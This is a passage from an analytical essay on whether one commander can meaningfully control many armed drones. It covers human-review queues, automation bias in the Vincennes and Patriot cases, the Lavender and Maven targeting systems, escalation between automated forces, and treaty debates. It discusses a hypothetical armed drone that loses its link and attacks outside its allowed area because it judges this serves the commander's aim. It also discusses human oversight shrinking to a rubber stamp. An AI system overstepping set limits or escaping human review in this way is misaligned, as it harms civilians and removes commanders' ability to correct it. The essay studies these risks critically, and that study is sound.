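| 108 | 90% | 300 seconds | 82% |
| 114 | 95% | 600 seconds | 90% |

If each drone makes 12 requests an hour, a request to an operator with one drone waits an average of 33 seconds for a decision. The average wait is 60 seconds when a commander has five drones and five minutes with nine. With ten drones, the queue keeps growing. This wait also reduces fan-out, and someone may be in danger until the commander decides.

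The formula assumes many short reviews and a few long ones. If every review took exactly 30 seconds, the mean time at 108 requests an hour would be 165 seconds instead of 300. In other ways the formula is too optimistic, because it leaves out fatigue and coordinated attacks. If an enemy sent ten drones at once, even a commander who had been idle would take five minutes to review all the requests, and by then the last drones would have hit something.

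A commander who receives 108 requests an hour could return the mean time to 60 seconds by refusing 48 of them. This might protect civilians if the refused requests were the most doubtful, but someone would have to sort the requests first, and a refused request might concern an enemy who is shooting at friendly troops.

Shorter reviews reduce the delay much more. If the commander spends 15 seconds on each request instead of 30, ρ falls to 0.45 and the mean time falls from 300 seconds to 27. But suppose one request in ten is a mistake, and a 30-second review catches 80% of them while a 15-second review catches 50%. Mistaken attacks would then rise from about two an hour to more than five.

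The commander could also approve requests in groups. If one 30-second review covers four vehicles, the commander has an average of 7.5 seconds for each. If one of them is a family's car, the commander may approve an attack on it along with the other three.

The last possibility is to delegate some decisions to software. It could deal with incoming drones and leave attacks on people to the commander, who would then have far fewer requests to review. Another approach is to put the commander "on the loop", with a set time to veto each attack. If that time is 30 seconds, 37% of reviews in the model would still be unfinished when the weapon fires, even with no queue. Armies may soon delegate more than this. *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (Kakissis, 2026) reports President Zelenskyy's warning that AI could lead battlefield decisions as early as 2027.

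### Iran Air Flight 655

Quick reviews are riskier when the reviewer expects the machine to be right. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without properly checking it against other evidence. It contributed to two well-documented disasters, though the crew in the earlier one would have done better to trust the ship's computer more.

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when an airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's military also used. The cruiser shot it down about seven minutes later, killing all 290 people aboard, according to Time. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) found that the captain, Will Rogers, had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire.

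The equipment contributed to the first mistake. An operator checked the aircraft's identification signal and saw a military code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. But the device only picked up signals from a set area, which the operator had to move by hand to follow the aircraft, and he had left it near the airport for almost 90 seconds. The inquiry concluded that the code could have come from a military aircraft on the ground. The ship's main computer system, Aegis, showed only the airliner's civilian code throughout.

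The crew then had several chances to correct the mistake. A sailor checked the timetable of civilian flights but did not find the aircraft. Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* attributes this partly to the dark control room, a change of time zone and the flight's late departure. One officer called out that it might be a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge this. But someone had already labelled the aircraft an F-14 on the large display that everyone could see, so the operator's mistake now looked like information from the computer.

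In the last half-minute or so before Rogers decided to fire, a crew member reported that the aircraft was descending, as an attacker might. According to the Aegis data, the aircraft was climbing the whole time. The inquiry called this "scenario fulfillment", meaning that the crew member unconsciously distorted the data to fit what he already believed. It found that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the computer's data.

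The large display did not show altitude, so crew members had to read the changing numbers on their own consoles. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who reviewed the inquiry, recommended a display that would show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. But he doubted that the false report had determined the outcome, and thought Rogers had no other prudent choice given what Rogers believed. The inquiry found no negligence by anyone in the US Navy.

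More time would probably have helped, because an attack would have looked less likely with each minute the aircraft kept climbing. But Rogers could not know that waiting was safe. The aircraft was getting 5 or 6 miles closer every minute, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the Stark, the year before. This supports Tony Thomas's point that an unmanned vessel could have risked waiting. Removing the crew would not have corrected the identification error, though, and a person supervising ten such vessels would have had less time to notice it.

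### Two Patriot mistakes

The Patriot crews who shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003 made the opposite mistake by trusting their system too much. The first aircraft was a British Tornado jet, hit on 22 March as it returned to its base in Kuwait. Both of its crew were killed. Patriot's computer had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the battery's crew thought it was coming straight at them.

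The British inquiry, summarised in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), found several contributing errors:

- The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, instead of those that Iraq was likely to have, so they were broad enough to fit a descending jet.
- The Tornado's identification system had a fault that its crew didn't know about.
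- The battery did not have the codes for a second identification system that all coalition aircraft used.
- Some of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could not see the wider picture of the airspace.

The battery's crew had about one minute to decide. Their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The inquiry found that if they had delayed, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The American investigation concluded that the crew had followed the rules and fired in "perceived self-defense" (US Department of Defense, *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, 2004).

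After this accident, commanders tried to slow the system down by keeping the batteries in automatic mode but putting the launchers on standby, so that someone would have to check again before a missile could fire. In April, radar interference created a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The officer in charge ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare them. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired, and the missile killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18.

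Hawley thinks the missile flew towards a target that did not exist and then found the F/A-18 with its own seeker. A Washington Post report in the AI Incident Database gives US Central Command's version, in which operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile. In both versions, several people saw the same wrong information and none stopped the attack. Having more people approve an attack therefore gives less protection than one might expect if they all rely on the same radar picture.

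The errors were extremely rare relative to the number of flights. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each Iraqi missile that Patriot engaged. When friendly aircraft outnumber missiles by that much, a large share of even a very accurate system's alarms will be false. If it mistakes one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it raises about four false alarms along with nine real ones, so almost a third of its alarms are false. Hawley counts two friendly aircraft among Patriot's 11 engagements, or 18%.

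Patriot may still have saved more lives than it took. The two accidents killed three people, so it saved lives overall if the nine Iraqi missiles would otherwise have killed more than three in total. But it could have provided that protection without the accidents. The Defense Science Board called for better identification of friendly aircraft, better links between air defence systems and more operator control.

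Operators can't easily provide that control if they spend nearly all their time watching a machine that works. According to Hawley, an American general described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". According to an army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had trained mainly for ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of the skills needed to track aircraft. Hawley had warned about such problems in a 1992 paper. He now doubts that anyone can reliably supervise a complex automated system, and argues that a system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic.

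The reaction to the second accident shows the risk of too much caution. The US Air Force required Patriot units to get its specific permission for every shot, and Hawley says this often takes too long to stop a ballistic missile. Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop. If it had, more people might have died because of the new rule than died in the accidents.

### Faster target lists in Gaza and Iran

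AI has also increased the pace of attacks on people and buildings, mainly by helping staff find targets. A target-recommendation system searches data and suggests what to attack, and a crewed jet, a missile or a drone may then carry out the strike. The recent campaigns in Gaza and Iran are therefore evidence about how people review a machine's suggestions, not about whether unmanned weapons save lives.

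In April 2024, the Israeli publications +972 and Local Call described Lavender, a system the Israeli military used to identify people to kill. *Israel's lethal AI* (Nover) summarises the reports that it marked about 37,000 people as suspected militants and was known to be wrong in about 10% of cases. An extract in Longreads (2024) quotes an intelligence source who spent about "20 seconds" on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the target was male. The source called the human role a "rubber stamp". Fortune (2024) reports that the military previously allowed such killings only after a thorough assessment found that the target was a senior Hamas operative.

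If these figures are right and the error rate was constant, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 people. Checking all 37,000 for 20 seconds each would take one person about 206 hours. But checking only the target's sex could catch only the women marked by mistake, and men whom Lavender had confused with militants would stay on the list. These numbers don't estimate deaths, because not everyone on the list was attacked.

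The Israeli military did not deny that Lavender exists. It said analysts "must conduct independent examinations" to verify that targets meet the legal definitions, according to The Conversation. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) reports that the military also rejected "outright" the claim that its AI tools were part of a policy to kill tens of thousands of people. The military's statement about analysts describes a rule, and the anonymous source describes what happened in practice, so both could be true. An Israeli intelligence officer said in 2023 that having a person review every AI-generated target was "not feasible at all". But the 20-second figure comes from one person and doesn't show how long other officers took.

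Strikes came even faster in the 2026 war with Iran. The United States hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of the Maven Smart System, ten times as many as it could have managed before, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. Maven combines satellite images, drone video and other data on one map, suggests targets and ranks the weapons that could hit them. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that the White House counted more than 13,000 targets by 8 April, after 38 days. That is an average of about 340 a day.

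These totals don't measure how carefully anyone checked each target, since staff may have prepared many of them months earlier. Staff size is more informative. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, an American targeting cell of about 20 people used Maven to match the performance of a cell of more than 2,000 people during the Iraq war. If each cell had to handle 1,000 targets in 24 hours, the larger one could spend 48 hours of staff time on each target and the smaller one about 29 minutes.

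Much of the lost time may have gone to collecting data. Drew Cukor, the first director of Project Maven, said that before such software, staff spent about 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. On that estimate, the larger cell would have analysed each target for about 86 minutes. Even if Maven did all the collecting, the smaller cell would have only 29 minutes per target, about a third as long. Cukor was speaking loosely and not about this cell, but on his estimate, software could save a great deal of routine work and still leave less time for judgment.

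Palantir, which makes the Maven Smart System, promotes an even greater reduction in staff. According to an opinion piece in Rudaw, Palantir's chief technology officer said that selecting a thousand targets took 50 to 100 analysts six months in 2003, and that one person did the equivalent in two weeks in 2026. At 12 hours a day, that person would have spent about 10 minutes on each target.

Human checking matters more when the system's suggestions are less accurate. Military Times cites Pentagon data published in 2024 in which Maven correctly identified about 60% of objects and human analysts 84%. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's rate fell below 30%. CSIS writes that the system has improved dramatically since the exercises, so its accuracy in 2026 was probably higher.

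Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign, said AI tools help staff "sift through vast amounts of data in seconds". He also said commanders keep the final decision, according to Ground News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in war against Iran*. Neither statement shows how much time officers had to question a suggestion from these tools.

On the first day of the war, a cruise missile hit a girls' school in the Iranian city of Minab. According to Klare, it killed more than 170 people, most of them children. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) cites reports that a preliminary American investigation found the United States responsible and blamed outdated targeting data. The school stood on land that had once been part of a military base.

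Whether AI contributed is disputed. Officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake, and blamed human error in wartime. Klare calls AI's role unclear, but reports a preliminary finding that the site had gone onto an AI-generated list without enough human supervision. The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* (2026) reports that many officers would have been responsible for checking the data.

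Later reports give evidence for both sides of the argument about speed. An analyst had noted changes at the site years before, but the note was missed because the military's computer systems were not connected, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation described by The Decoder. Better software might have shown the note to the strike's planners. But officials had also bypassed repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, three sources told CNN (The New Arab, *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, 2026). This suggests the attackers had the information they needed to be careful and went ahead without using it.

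The Pentagon had not released its findings or accepted responsibility five months after the attack, according to Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* (2026). Egypt Independent (2026) reports that, according to members of Congress, the investigator submitted a first version in April and Central Command has held it since.

A building can't move, so waiting a day to check it would usually do little harm. Commanders may still want to hit many places at once at the start of a war, before the enemy can hide people and weapons. But that is a much stronger reason to hurry when the target is a missile launcher than when it is a site nobody has checked for years. A crewed bomber sent to the same coordinates would probably have hit the school too. A drone circling overhead first might have shown the children, if someone had had time to watch the video.

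### Machines that respond to each other

When both sides automate their decisions, each may respond to the other faster than people can intervene. Suppose two fleets of unmanned boats are patrolling the same strait, and each boat will return fire within five seconds. A false radar track like the one in 2003 makes one boat shoot. If its commander takes 60 seconds to decide whether to order a ceasefire, the two fleets can exchange 12 rounds of fire, or 60 rounds with the 300-second delay of a busy commander. By then, each side may have good reason to think the other has started a war.

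Chinese scholars call combat that moves too fast for humans to control a battlefield "singularity", and some Americans call it "hyperwar" (CNAS, 2021). Researchers at CNAS, a think tank, warn that people might lose control over how a conflict escalates and find it harder to end. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* mentions a similar fear of "flash wars".

RAND, an American research organisation, explored this danger in a wargame about a future crisis in East Asia. China was the region's strongest power, the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance it, and all four had autonomous systems. Yuna Wong, who led the study, says in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that the team had wondered whether robots might destroy one another without anyone caring much. Instead, the machines escalated in ways that people did not expect and could not manage. Eventually the fighting killed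 people, and Wong says it was "a different game after that."

The players also signaled resolve by changing how much freedom they gave their systems, according to RAND. This is risky because a setting meant as a threat also changes how the machine will respond to an accident. RAND adds that machines will probably be worse than people at interpreting signals, especially an opponent's attempt to calm things down.

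RAND calls the study exploratory, and it is weak evidence about how likely such a war is, because a single game can reveal a danger that planners had missed but can't show how often it would arise. The machines in a wargame also behave as its designers and players think they would, and nobody has seen two large autonomous forces meet in a real crisis. Real machines might be more cautious, or might fail in ways that no player thought of.

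Losing a machine does not always have to lead to escalation. A government can ignore the loss of an uncrewed boat more easily than the death of a crew, so its leaders have time to talk if the boats stop shooting. Militaries could build in a pause by, for example, letting a boat defend itself once but requiring a person's approval before it pursues the attacker. An enemy that kept firing during the pause might sink more boats, which would cost money but kill no one as long as no people were nearby.

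Agreement between the two sides would help but may not be necessary. In another wargame, run by CNAS and the Hoover Institution, experts considered rules to keep American and Chinese unmanned systems from colliding or escalating. According to Breaking Defense, they concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt such rules even if China rejects or breaks them.

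## Can one commander of many machines keep meaningful control?

A person who launches 12 armed drones with one order has some control over them, but many diplomats, lawyers and campaigners call for "meaningful human control", which means that people understand an attack well enough, and have enough time and power to intervene, to be responsible for it. The debate is mostly about autonomous weapons in general, and little of it is about how many weapons one person directs. It still matters for one-to-many command, because a commander of many armed drones will probably leave some of the choice of targets to software.

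### Four conditions for control

*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea of meaningful human control to a fear that autonomous weapons could operate over a wide area for a long time with no human supervisor. Scholars such as Horowitz and Scharre had taken up the idea by 2015. There is still no agreed definition, but the paper draws on two others, from 2019 and 2020, that identify four conditions common to existing definitions.

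The operator must have enough training and experience to judge the weapon and the situation, and the system must supply clear, reliable information. The operator must also have time to understand what is happening and still be able to intervene, for instance by calling off an attack on a particular target. The weapon must be predictable, which takes good design and extensive testing. People must be accountable for it at every stage from design to disposal.

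These conditions are hard to meet when a commander gives a group of machines only an area, a time limit and a type of target. Suppose a commander orders 12 exploding drones to search a valley for an hour and attack any military trucks they find. In tests, the software recognised 90% of military trucks and mistook 2% of civilian trucks for military ones. The commander expects 10 military and 100 civilian trucks to pass, so the drones should hit about nine military trucks and two civilian ones.

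The commander can foresee roughly how many mistakes the drones will make, but not which trucks they will hit. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of war, considers this a basic problem with autonomous weapons. It warns in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) that users "likely will not know who or what will be struck".

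Even the rough forecast holds only while the valley stays as the commander expects. If people start to flee a nearby town and 500 civilian trucks pass within the hour, the software will mistake about 10 of them for military trucks. The 12 drones would then have 19 apparent targets. If the trucks came in random sequence, about six of the drones would hit civilians, even though the commander's order and the software had not changed.

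A shorter task reduces this danger. In 10 minutes, about 83 of the 500 civilian trucks would pass, and the software would misidentify one or two of them. The commander could then look at the valley again before giving another order. A smaller area also helps if it contains less traffic.

Control also depends on the type of target. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) recommends that armies use autonomous weapons only against "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, missiles, military radars and warships. A bus is a lawful target while it carries troops, but it may be carrying civilians by the time a drone finds it. A tank is much less likely to become a civilian object between the order and the attack.

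Whether the commander can stop a mistake depends on the radio link and on how far apart the attacks are. If the drones in the valley strike five minutes apart and send back video, a commander who sees the first one hit a family's truck can recall the other 11. If all 12 strike within 30 seconds, the recall will probably come too late. An operator with a single exploding drone may also be too late to stop it, but can learn from the mistake before launching another.

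Recalling all 12 drones is also easier than stopping the one that has picked the wrong truck, because the commander must first notice the mistake. Research on operators' workload gives little reason to expect a commander to notice it during a busy attack.

One commander of many machines could keep a fair amount of control over a short attack on tanks in an area with few civilians, if the army has tested the software in similar places. The same commander would have far less control over a long hunt for people near a town, even with the same number of drones.

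### Who answers for a mistake?

Suppose a drone in the valley kills a family. Gerald Mako, who studies military uses of AI at Cambridge, writes in Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) that commanders remain legally responsible for the systems they use, but that accountability becomes less clear when software selects the targets. The engineers, the manufacturer, the commander or the state that authorised the weapon could be accountable.

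Hepworth and colleagues think critics exaggerate this "accountability gap". They argue that people make a series of decisions before a weapon reaches the battlefield, so there is always a chain of responsibility. Somebody did decide to launch the drones, but it doesn't follow that this person is to blame for the family's deaths.

The commander would clearly be to blame for launching if they knew that families were fleeing through the valley. But if a software update the night before had raised the error rate from 2% to 10% and nobody had told the commander, most of the blame would belong to whoever released the update without testing it properly. Small Wars Journal warns that military institutions design their rules around hardware that changes slowly, while an update can greatly expand what a weapon does within a week.

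At a 10% error rate, the drones would mistake about 10 of the usual 100 civilian trucks for military ones. A commander who launched all 12 drones at once could kill several families before anyone discovered the fault. Separate operators using the same update could also kill several families, but if they launched at different times, the others might learn of the first mistake in time to stop.

An inquiry would also have to find out what happened. Drones that work without a data link may leave no operator logs or video, as Mako points out, so an army could more easily deny a violation. Unless someone can show who gave the order, what that person knew and what the software did, no one can be held responsible in practice.

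### Command instead of control

Hepworth and colleagues, who work at Australian universities and RAND Australia, propose replacing meaningful human control with "meaningful human command". The term comes from a 2023 paper by Devitt, who suggested that commanders write directives in advance for what a machine may do, much as patients do for their future medical care. Hepworth and colleagues base their version on mission command, a method that most Western armies say they use with human subordinates.

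Under mission command, officers tell subordinates what to achieve and why, set limits, and let them decide how to do it. The method goes back about 150 years to the Prussian army. It suits battles in which officers are out of contact or know less about local conditions than their subordinates do.

The main argument for treating machines this way is that war makes constant supervision impractical. An enemy can jam the radio link that an operator needs to intervene, and waiting for a person to decide loses the speed the army bought the machine for. Hepworth and colleagues find it paradoxical to build a machine that can act alone and then restrict it so a person can control it. They also note that armies already assign responsibility through command.

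They illustrate the proposal with an invented story about a ground robot that evacuates an unconscious soldier. The robot offers three routes. The commander chooses one with partial cover, then tells the robot in ordinary language to put concealment ahead of speed and to report any detour that adds more than 5% to the journey. When the dry track throws up dust, the robot slows to stay hidden. This adds 2% to 3%, so it needs no approval.

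A fallen tree then blocks the track, and the only suitable detour adds 7%. The robot sends a request for permission, but the message doesn't get through. It takes the detour anyway, because the commander's broader aim is to save the soldier. The commander receives the request during the detour and approves it, and the soldier reaches the hospital.

Taking the detour was sensible, and a human driver would probably have done the same. But an armed drone that behaved like this could be dangerous. Suppose a commander tells it to attack only inside a certain area and to ask before leaving it. If the link fails, the drone might attack outside the area because this seems to serve the commander's aim, and nobody could stop it. A weapon that loses contact should usually have less freedom. For instance, it might be allowed only to fly home or to attack targets the commander has already approved.

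The story also involves only one robot. The commander needs time to compare routes, weigh speed against concealment and read the robot's messages, and would need much more time for ten robots with ten different missions. Hepworth and colleagues suggest that a machine could divide its mission and delegate the parts to other machines. That would spare the commander most of the work, but it would also add steps between the commander's order and an attack, and a restriction could get lost at any of them.

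### Can a machine refuse an order?

Mission command relies on subordinates who understand their orders. In a 2020 paper that Hepworth and colleagues discuss, Bunker assessed which of mission command's principles could apply to machines. He thought machines could accept risk but could not take part in mutual trust. His answer was "yes and no" for shared understanding, the commander's intent, orders and initiative.

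Hepworth and colleagues agree with him about trust, but change those four answers to "yes", two of them with qualifications. They cite recent advances in AI but also rely on their own story. The robot in it interprets its orders well because they wrote it that way, so the story illustrates their hopes for machines but isn't evidence that machines can fulfil them.

A soldier ordered to stop every truck in the valley can fill in much that the officer left out. If the trucks turn out to be full of children, the soldier will probably realise that the officer didn't mean them, and can hold fire and report back. A soldier can also refuse a clearly unlawful order.

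AI models can now interpret orders in ordinary language too, and developers train many of them to refuse some requests. But a soldier's ability to refuse protects civilians partly because the officer can't remove it. The army or its supplier decides what a drone's software will refuse, and can change those rules.

Human subordinates do not always prevent unlawful attacks. Some obey unlawful orders out of fear or loyalty, and some attack civilians without any order. A machine that reliably spared ambulances would be better than a soldier who sometimes attacked them. But an army that replaced soldiers with machines would also lose people who might have objected to unlawful orders.

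Machines with the same software also tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each of ten soldiers has a 10% chance of misreading an ambiguous order. On average one soldier gets it wrong, and the others may notice and object. If ten identical drones have a 10% chance of all misreading it together, the average is still one drone per mission, but all ten attack the wrong people in about one mission out of ten. A test of a few missions could easily miss the problem.

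Unlike a drone, a human subordinate also shares responsibility with the officer who gave the order, and can be put on trial for how he carried it out. Hepworth and colleagues would rely on established military rules to hold the unit as a whole accountable. A unit can compensate victims and change its procedures, but individuals may take more care if they know they could be punished themselves.

The proposal departs less from meaningful human control than its name suggests. Hepworth and colleagues still want trained commanders, tested machines, clear limits and human accountability. They mainly give up the requirement that someone can step in at any moment. This is often a good trade for a supply robot, but with a weapon it removes the last chance to correct a mistake, so the limits set beforehand have to be much better.

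### What governments and the Red Cross want

The main American policy, the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, requires autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Pentagon issued it in 2012. According to Small Wars Journal, a 2023 revision refined the definitions and strengthened testing and review but kept that requirement. The journal still treated the 2023 version as current in August 2026.

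"Appropriate" judgment need not mean approving every attack. A commander who sets a narrow task for drones that the army has tested thoroughly could argue that choosing the task satisfied the requirement. Mako thinks the directive is ambiguous about this, especially when jamming cuts the link between commander and drones, and wants the Pentagon to specify when drones may operate without a person in the loop. Until it does, two American commanders could reasonably disagree about whether the order to attack trucks in the valley is acceptable.

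Negotiators in Geneva have had similar trouble with wording. They have replaced "meaningful human control" with "context-appropriate human judgement and control", according to Hepworth and colleagues. The new phrase allows for the different kinds of control needed by a ship's crew facing missiles and a unit attacking a village. But it doesn't specify what each context requires, and delegates were still debating its meaning in September 2025, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025).

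The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons systems, describes an autonomous weapon system as a "functionally integrated combination of one or more weapons and technological components". Twelve drones under one commander that share software and divide targets among themselves could therefore count as a single system. If so, an army would have to show that it can predict how the whole group behaves, which is harder than testing one drone 12 times.

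The ICRC wants stricter rules than the experts agreed on. The draft it commented on in August would ban using these weapons where people can't anticipate and limit the effects of an attack as the law of war requires. The ICRC supports this ban but wants to restore the restriction to military objectives by nature, which was in earlier drafts until the experts removed it. It also wants to ban weapons triggered by a person's "presence, proximity or contact".

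The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic fighting in which autonomous weapons could attack people without a significant risk of breaking the law. The weapons would have to recognise civilians, as well as wounded or surrendering soldiers, whom the law also protects. The ICRC also fears that police forces, armed groups or criminals would get hold of such weapons.

Under these rules, one commander could still send a group of drones to attack tanks if the effects were predictable enough, but could not order them to find and attack infantry autonomously. The rules would not affect supply drones, however many one person commanded.

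Many governments want a binding treaty. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to move towards negotiations on the basis of the draft, according to Reaching Critical Will. In its resolution *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the UN General Assembly called on countries to work towards completing the draft "with a view to future negotiations". By the middle of the November 2026 review conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, Jurist reports. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the effort.

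The United States and Russia opposed a mandate to negotiate a treaty. According to Jurist, the United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that the existing law of war already covers autonomous weapons. Supporters of a treaty answer that the people who wrote that law did not have automated targeting in mind.

Both arguments have some merit. Existing law forbids attacks on civilians and indiscriminate attacks with any weapon, so it would apply to the drones in the valley. But it has no specific rule on how long a drone may search unsupervised or whether such a drone may attack people. Mako also objects to a total ban because hostile states might ignore it. He wants the United States to promote international standards for testing and accountability instead. Such standards could reduce accidents, but they would do little to restrain a government that deliberately accepts a high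 error rate.

### The Geneva conference of November 2026

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) restricts weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike civilians and fighters indiscriminately. Its 128 member countries decide by consensus, so one country can block a proposal. According to an automatic UN transcript, the chair of their expert group told delegates that the group had adopted its report on autonomous weapons by consensus on 4 September 2026. The review conference had to decide whether to turn this work into treaty negotiations.

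The conference did not agree to do so. It gave the expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an international instrument, after five days of talks that ran into the early hours of 21 November. The conference's president, the Swiss diplomat Julien Thöni, said some countries objected to the word "negotiate", according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). The mandate asks states "to elaborate by consensus", according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report.

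Countries postponed choosing between a binding protocol and a non-binding framework until the drafting is finished. The Swiss foreign ministry called the outcome a "significant step forward", Jurist reports, while Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down". The ICRC (2026) said it regretted the failure to agree on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate.

The campaigners' disappointment is understandable, because the states that blocked negotiations can also block the final text. But the mandate lets work on the draft continue, and Thöni expects that work to establish which weapons the law of war forbids and which ones countries could regulate. Even if everything goes to plan, no new CCW rule will apply until after 2028, because countries would still have to adopt and ratify a protocol once the drafting ends. Until then, how much control one commander must keep over a group of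 armed drones will depend largely on how each army interprets existing law and its own policies.

### Ten drones near Chasiv Yar

One reported attack in Ukraine would fail all the usual tests of human control while it was under way. In an account published by New Scientist in June 2026, Ukrainian drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy said that Ukrainian forces sent ten small drones towards Russian positions near Chasiv Yar, west of Bakhmut, around mid-2024. According to Small Wars Journal, the drones cut their communications, searched for targets with onboard AI and attacked with no human involved in the final decision.

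"Everything it sees will be killed," Kokhanovskyy said, according to UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*. He said operators later flew other drones over the area and found that the attack had hit "a couple of soldiers" and a truck.

Kokhanovskyy is the only source for the story. He works in the industry that makes such weapons, and Ukraine's government has not confirmed the attack. His account gives the number of drones, the place and the results, which are modest for ten drones, and this makes it a little easier to believe. But a single account of an event two years earlier is weak evidence, especially when nobody has published video or mission records.

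If the account is accurate, people controlled the attack only by choosing the place and programming the drones before launch. They could not see the targets or call off a strike. Whether they could foresee the results would depend on whether civilians were still in the area and how well the software distinguished civilians from soldiers. A later inspection from the air might not have found everyone the drones hit.

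Ukraine's defence ministry forbids fully autonomous operation and requires a person to verify targets in the final stage, according to UNITED24 Media. The same article says Ukraine has no official policy or framework for deploying autonomous weapons, so it is unclear how the ministry enforces these rules or whether they applied in 2024. Ukraine has also supported UN resolutions that stress the role of people in the use of force.

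Andrew Hoskins, a professor at the University of Edinburgh who studies AI and war, told the outlet that a country facing an existential threat "will use whatever means possible". His prediction is a reason to doubt that governments would follow a written rule in a desperate war, but it does not show whether breaking the rule would save lives.

### Would more control mean fewer deaths?

No known study compares deaths from the same weapons under different degrees of human control. The effect of more control on deaths probably depends on how an army increases it. Better training and more realistic tests can reduce mistakes without slowing attacks. Requiring a person to approve each attack can also prevent mistakes, but it blocks some attacks that would have saved lives.

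In the original valley example, the 12 drones hit nine military trucks and two civilian ones. Suppose the army now requires approval for each attack. Jamming blocks half of the requests, and the commander catches 80% of the mistakes in the rest. The drones would then hit an average of 4.5 military trucks and 0.2 civilian ones. If two people die in each civilian truck, the rule saves 3.6 civilians.

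But 4.5 more military trucks get through with ammunition. If each load kills an average of 0.5 soldiers on the commander's side, the rule leads to 2.25 more deaths on that side, fewer than the number of civilians it saves. If each load kills one soldier, it leads to 4.5 more deaths, which exceeds the number of civilians saved. The break-even point is 0.8 deaths per load. If enemy lives also count and every military truck that the drones would have hit has one driver, the rule spares 4.5 drivers as well, and the break-even point rises to 1.8.

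A real commander may also catch fewer mistakes than the one in this example. Hoskins calls the idea of a human in the loop "nonsensical" because operators are under constant pressure to defer to the AI. If the commander catches only 20% of mistakes instead of 80%, the drones still hit fewer civilian trucks than before, but mostly because of the jamming. An army could get the same benefit by launching fewer drones.

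The war in Ukraine is strong evidence that human control does not guarantee civilians' safety. A pilot watching live video probably steered most of the short-range drones that have hurt civilians there. That is about as direct as control gets, yet UN investigators found that some pilots appeared to have attacked civilians on purpose.

The fall in civilian deaths from American drone strikes in Pakistan is more encouraging. People approved the strikes both before and after the "near certainty" rule, which only raised the standard for approval. If the rule did cause much of the fall, the instructions an army gives its commanders may matter as much as whether a commander has to approve each strike.

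### If the machine killed fewer people

Some people object to machines that choose whom to kill, even if the machines would make fewer mistakes. The ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026) makes the moral case against letting machines decide who lives or dies, and a lower death toll would not be enough to answer it.

Suppose human commanders would kill ten civilians in a campaign and autonomous drones would kill eight. Someone who cares only about the number of deaths should choose the drones, but someone who accepts the moral argument may still reject them. That argument holds that killing is so serious that a person should have to consider it and answer for it, and a program that matches shapes to a category doesn't do either of those things.

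One objection is that two more people would die for a principle they might not have shared. Artillery crews also often kill people whom nobody has looked at or thought about individually. Defenders of the principle can reply that the crew at least chose to fire at that place at that moment. That difference is real, but it is smaller when a commander sends drones to a narrow area for ten minutes and larger when the drones may hunt for days.

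The ICRC's proposals rest on both kinds of argument. The August ICRC paper relies mainly on the risk of breaking the law, which better software could reduce. It would also let autonomous weapons attack tanks and warships, although people are usually inside them. This is consistent with protecting civilians, since few of them are in tanks. It is harder to reconcile with the idea that a machine must never decide who dies, because an attack on a tank can kill its crew just as a drone can kill an infantry soldier it recognised by his shape.

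The moral argument allows one person to command many machines, but it could limit the number, because someone has to give each killing real thought. A commander who approves attacks on four vehicles after one quick look has formally made four decisions. But if the moral requirement is that a person consider whether these particular people should die, the commander may not have met it for any of the attacks, even if all four vehicles turn out to be full of enemy soldiers.

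## Do deaths fall overall, or does one side's safety bring more fighting?

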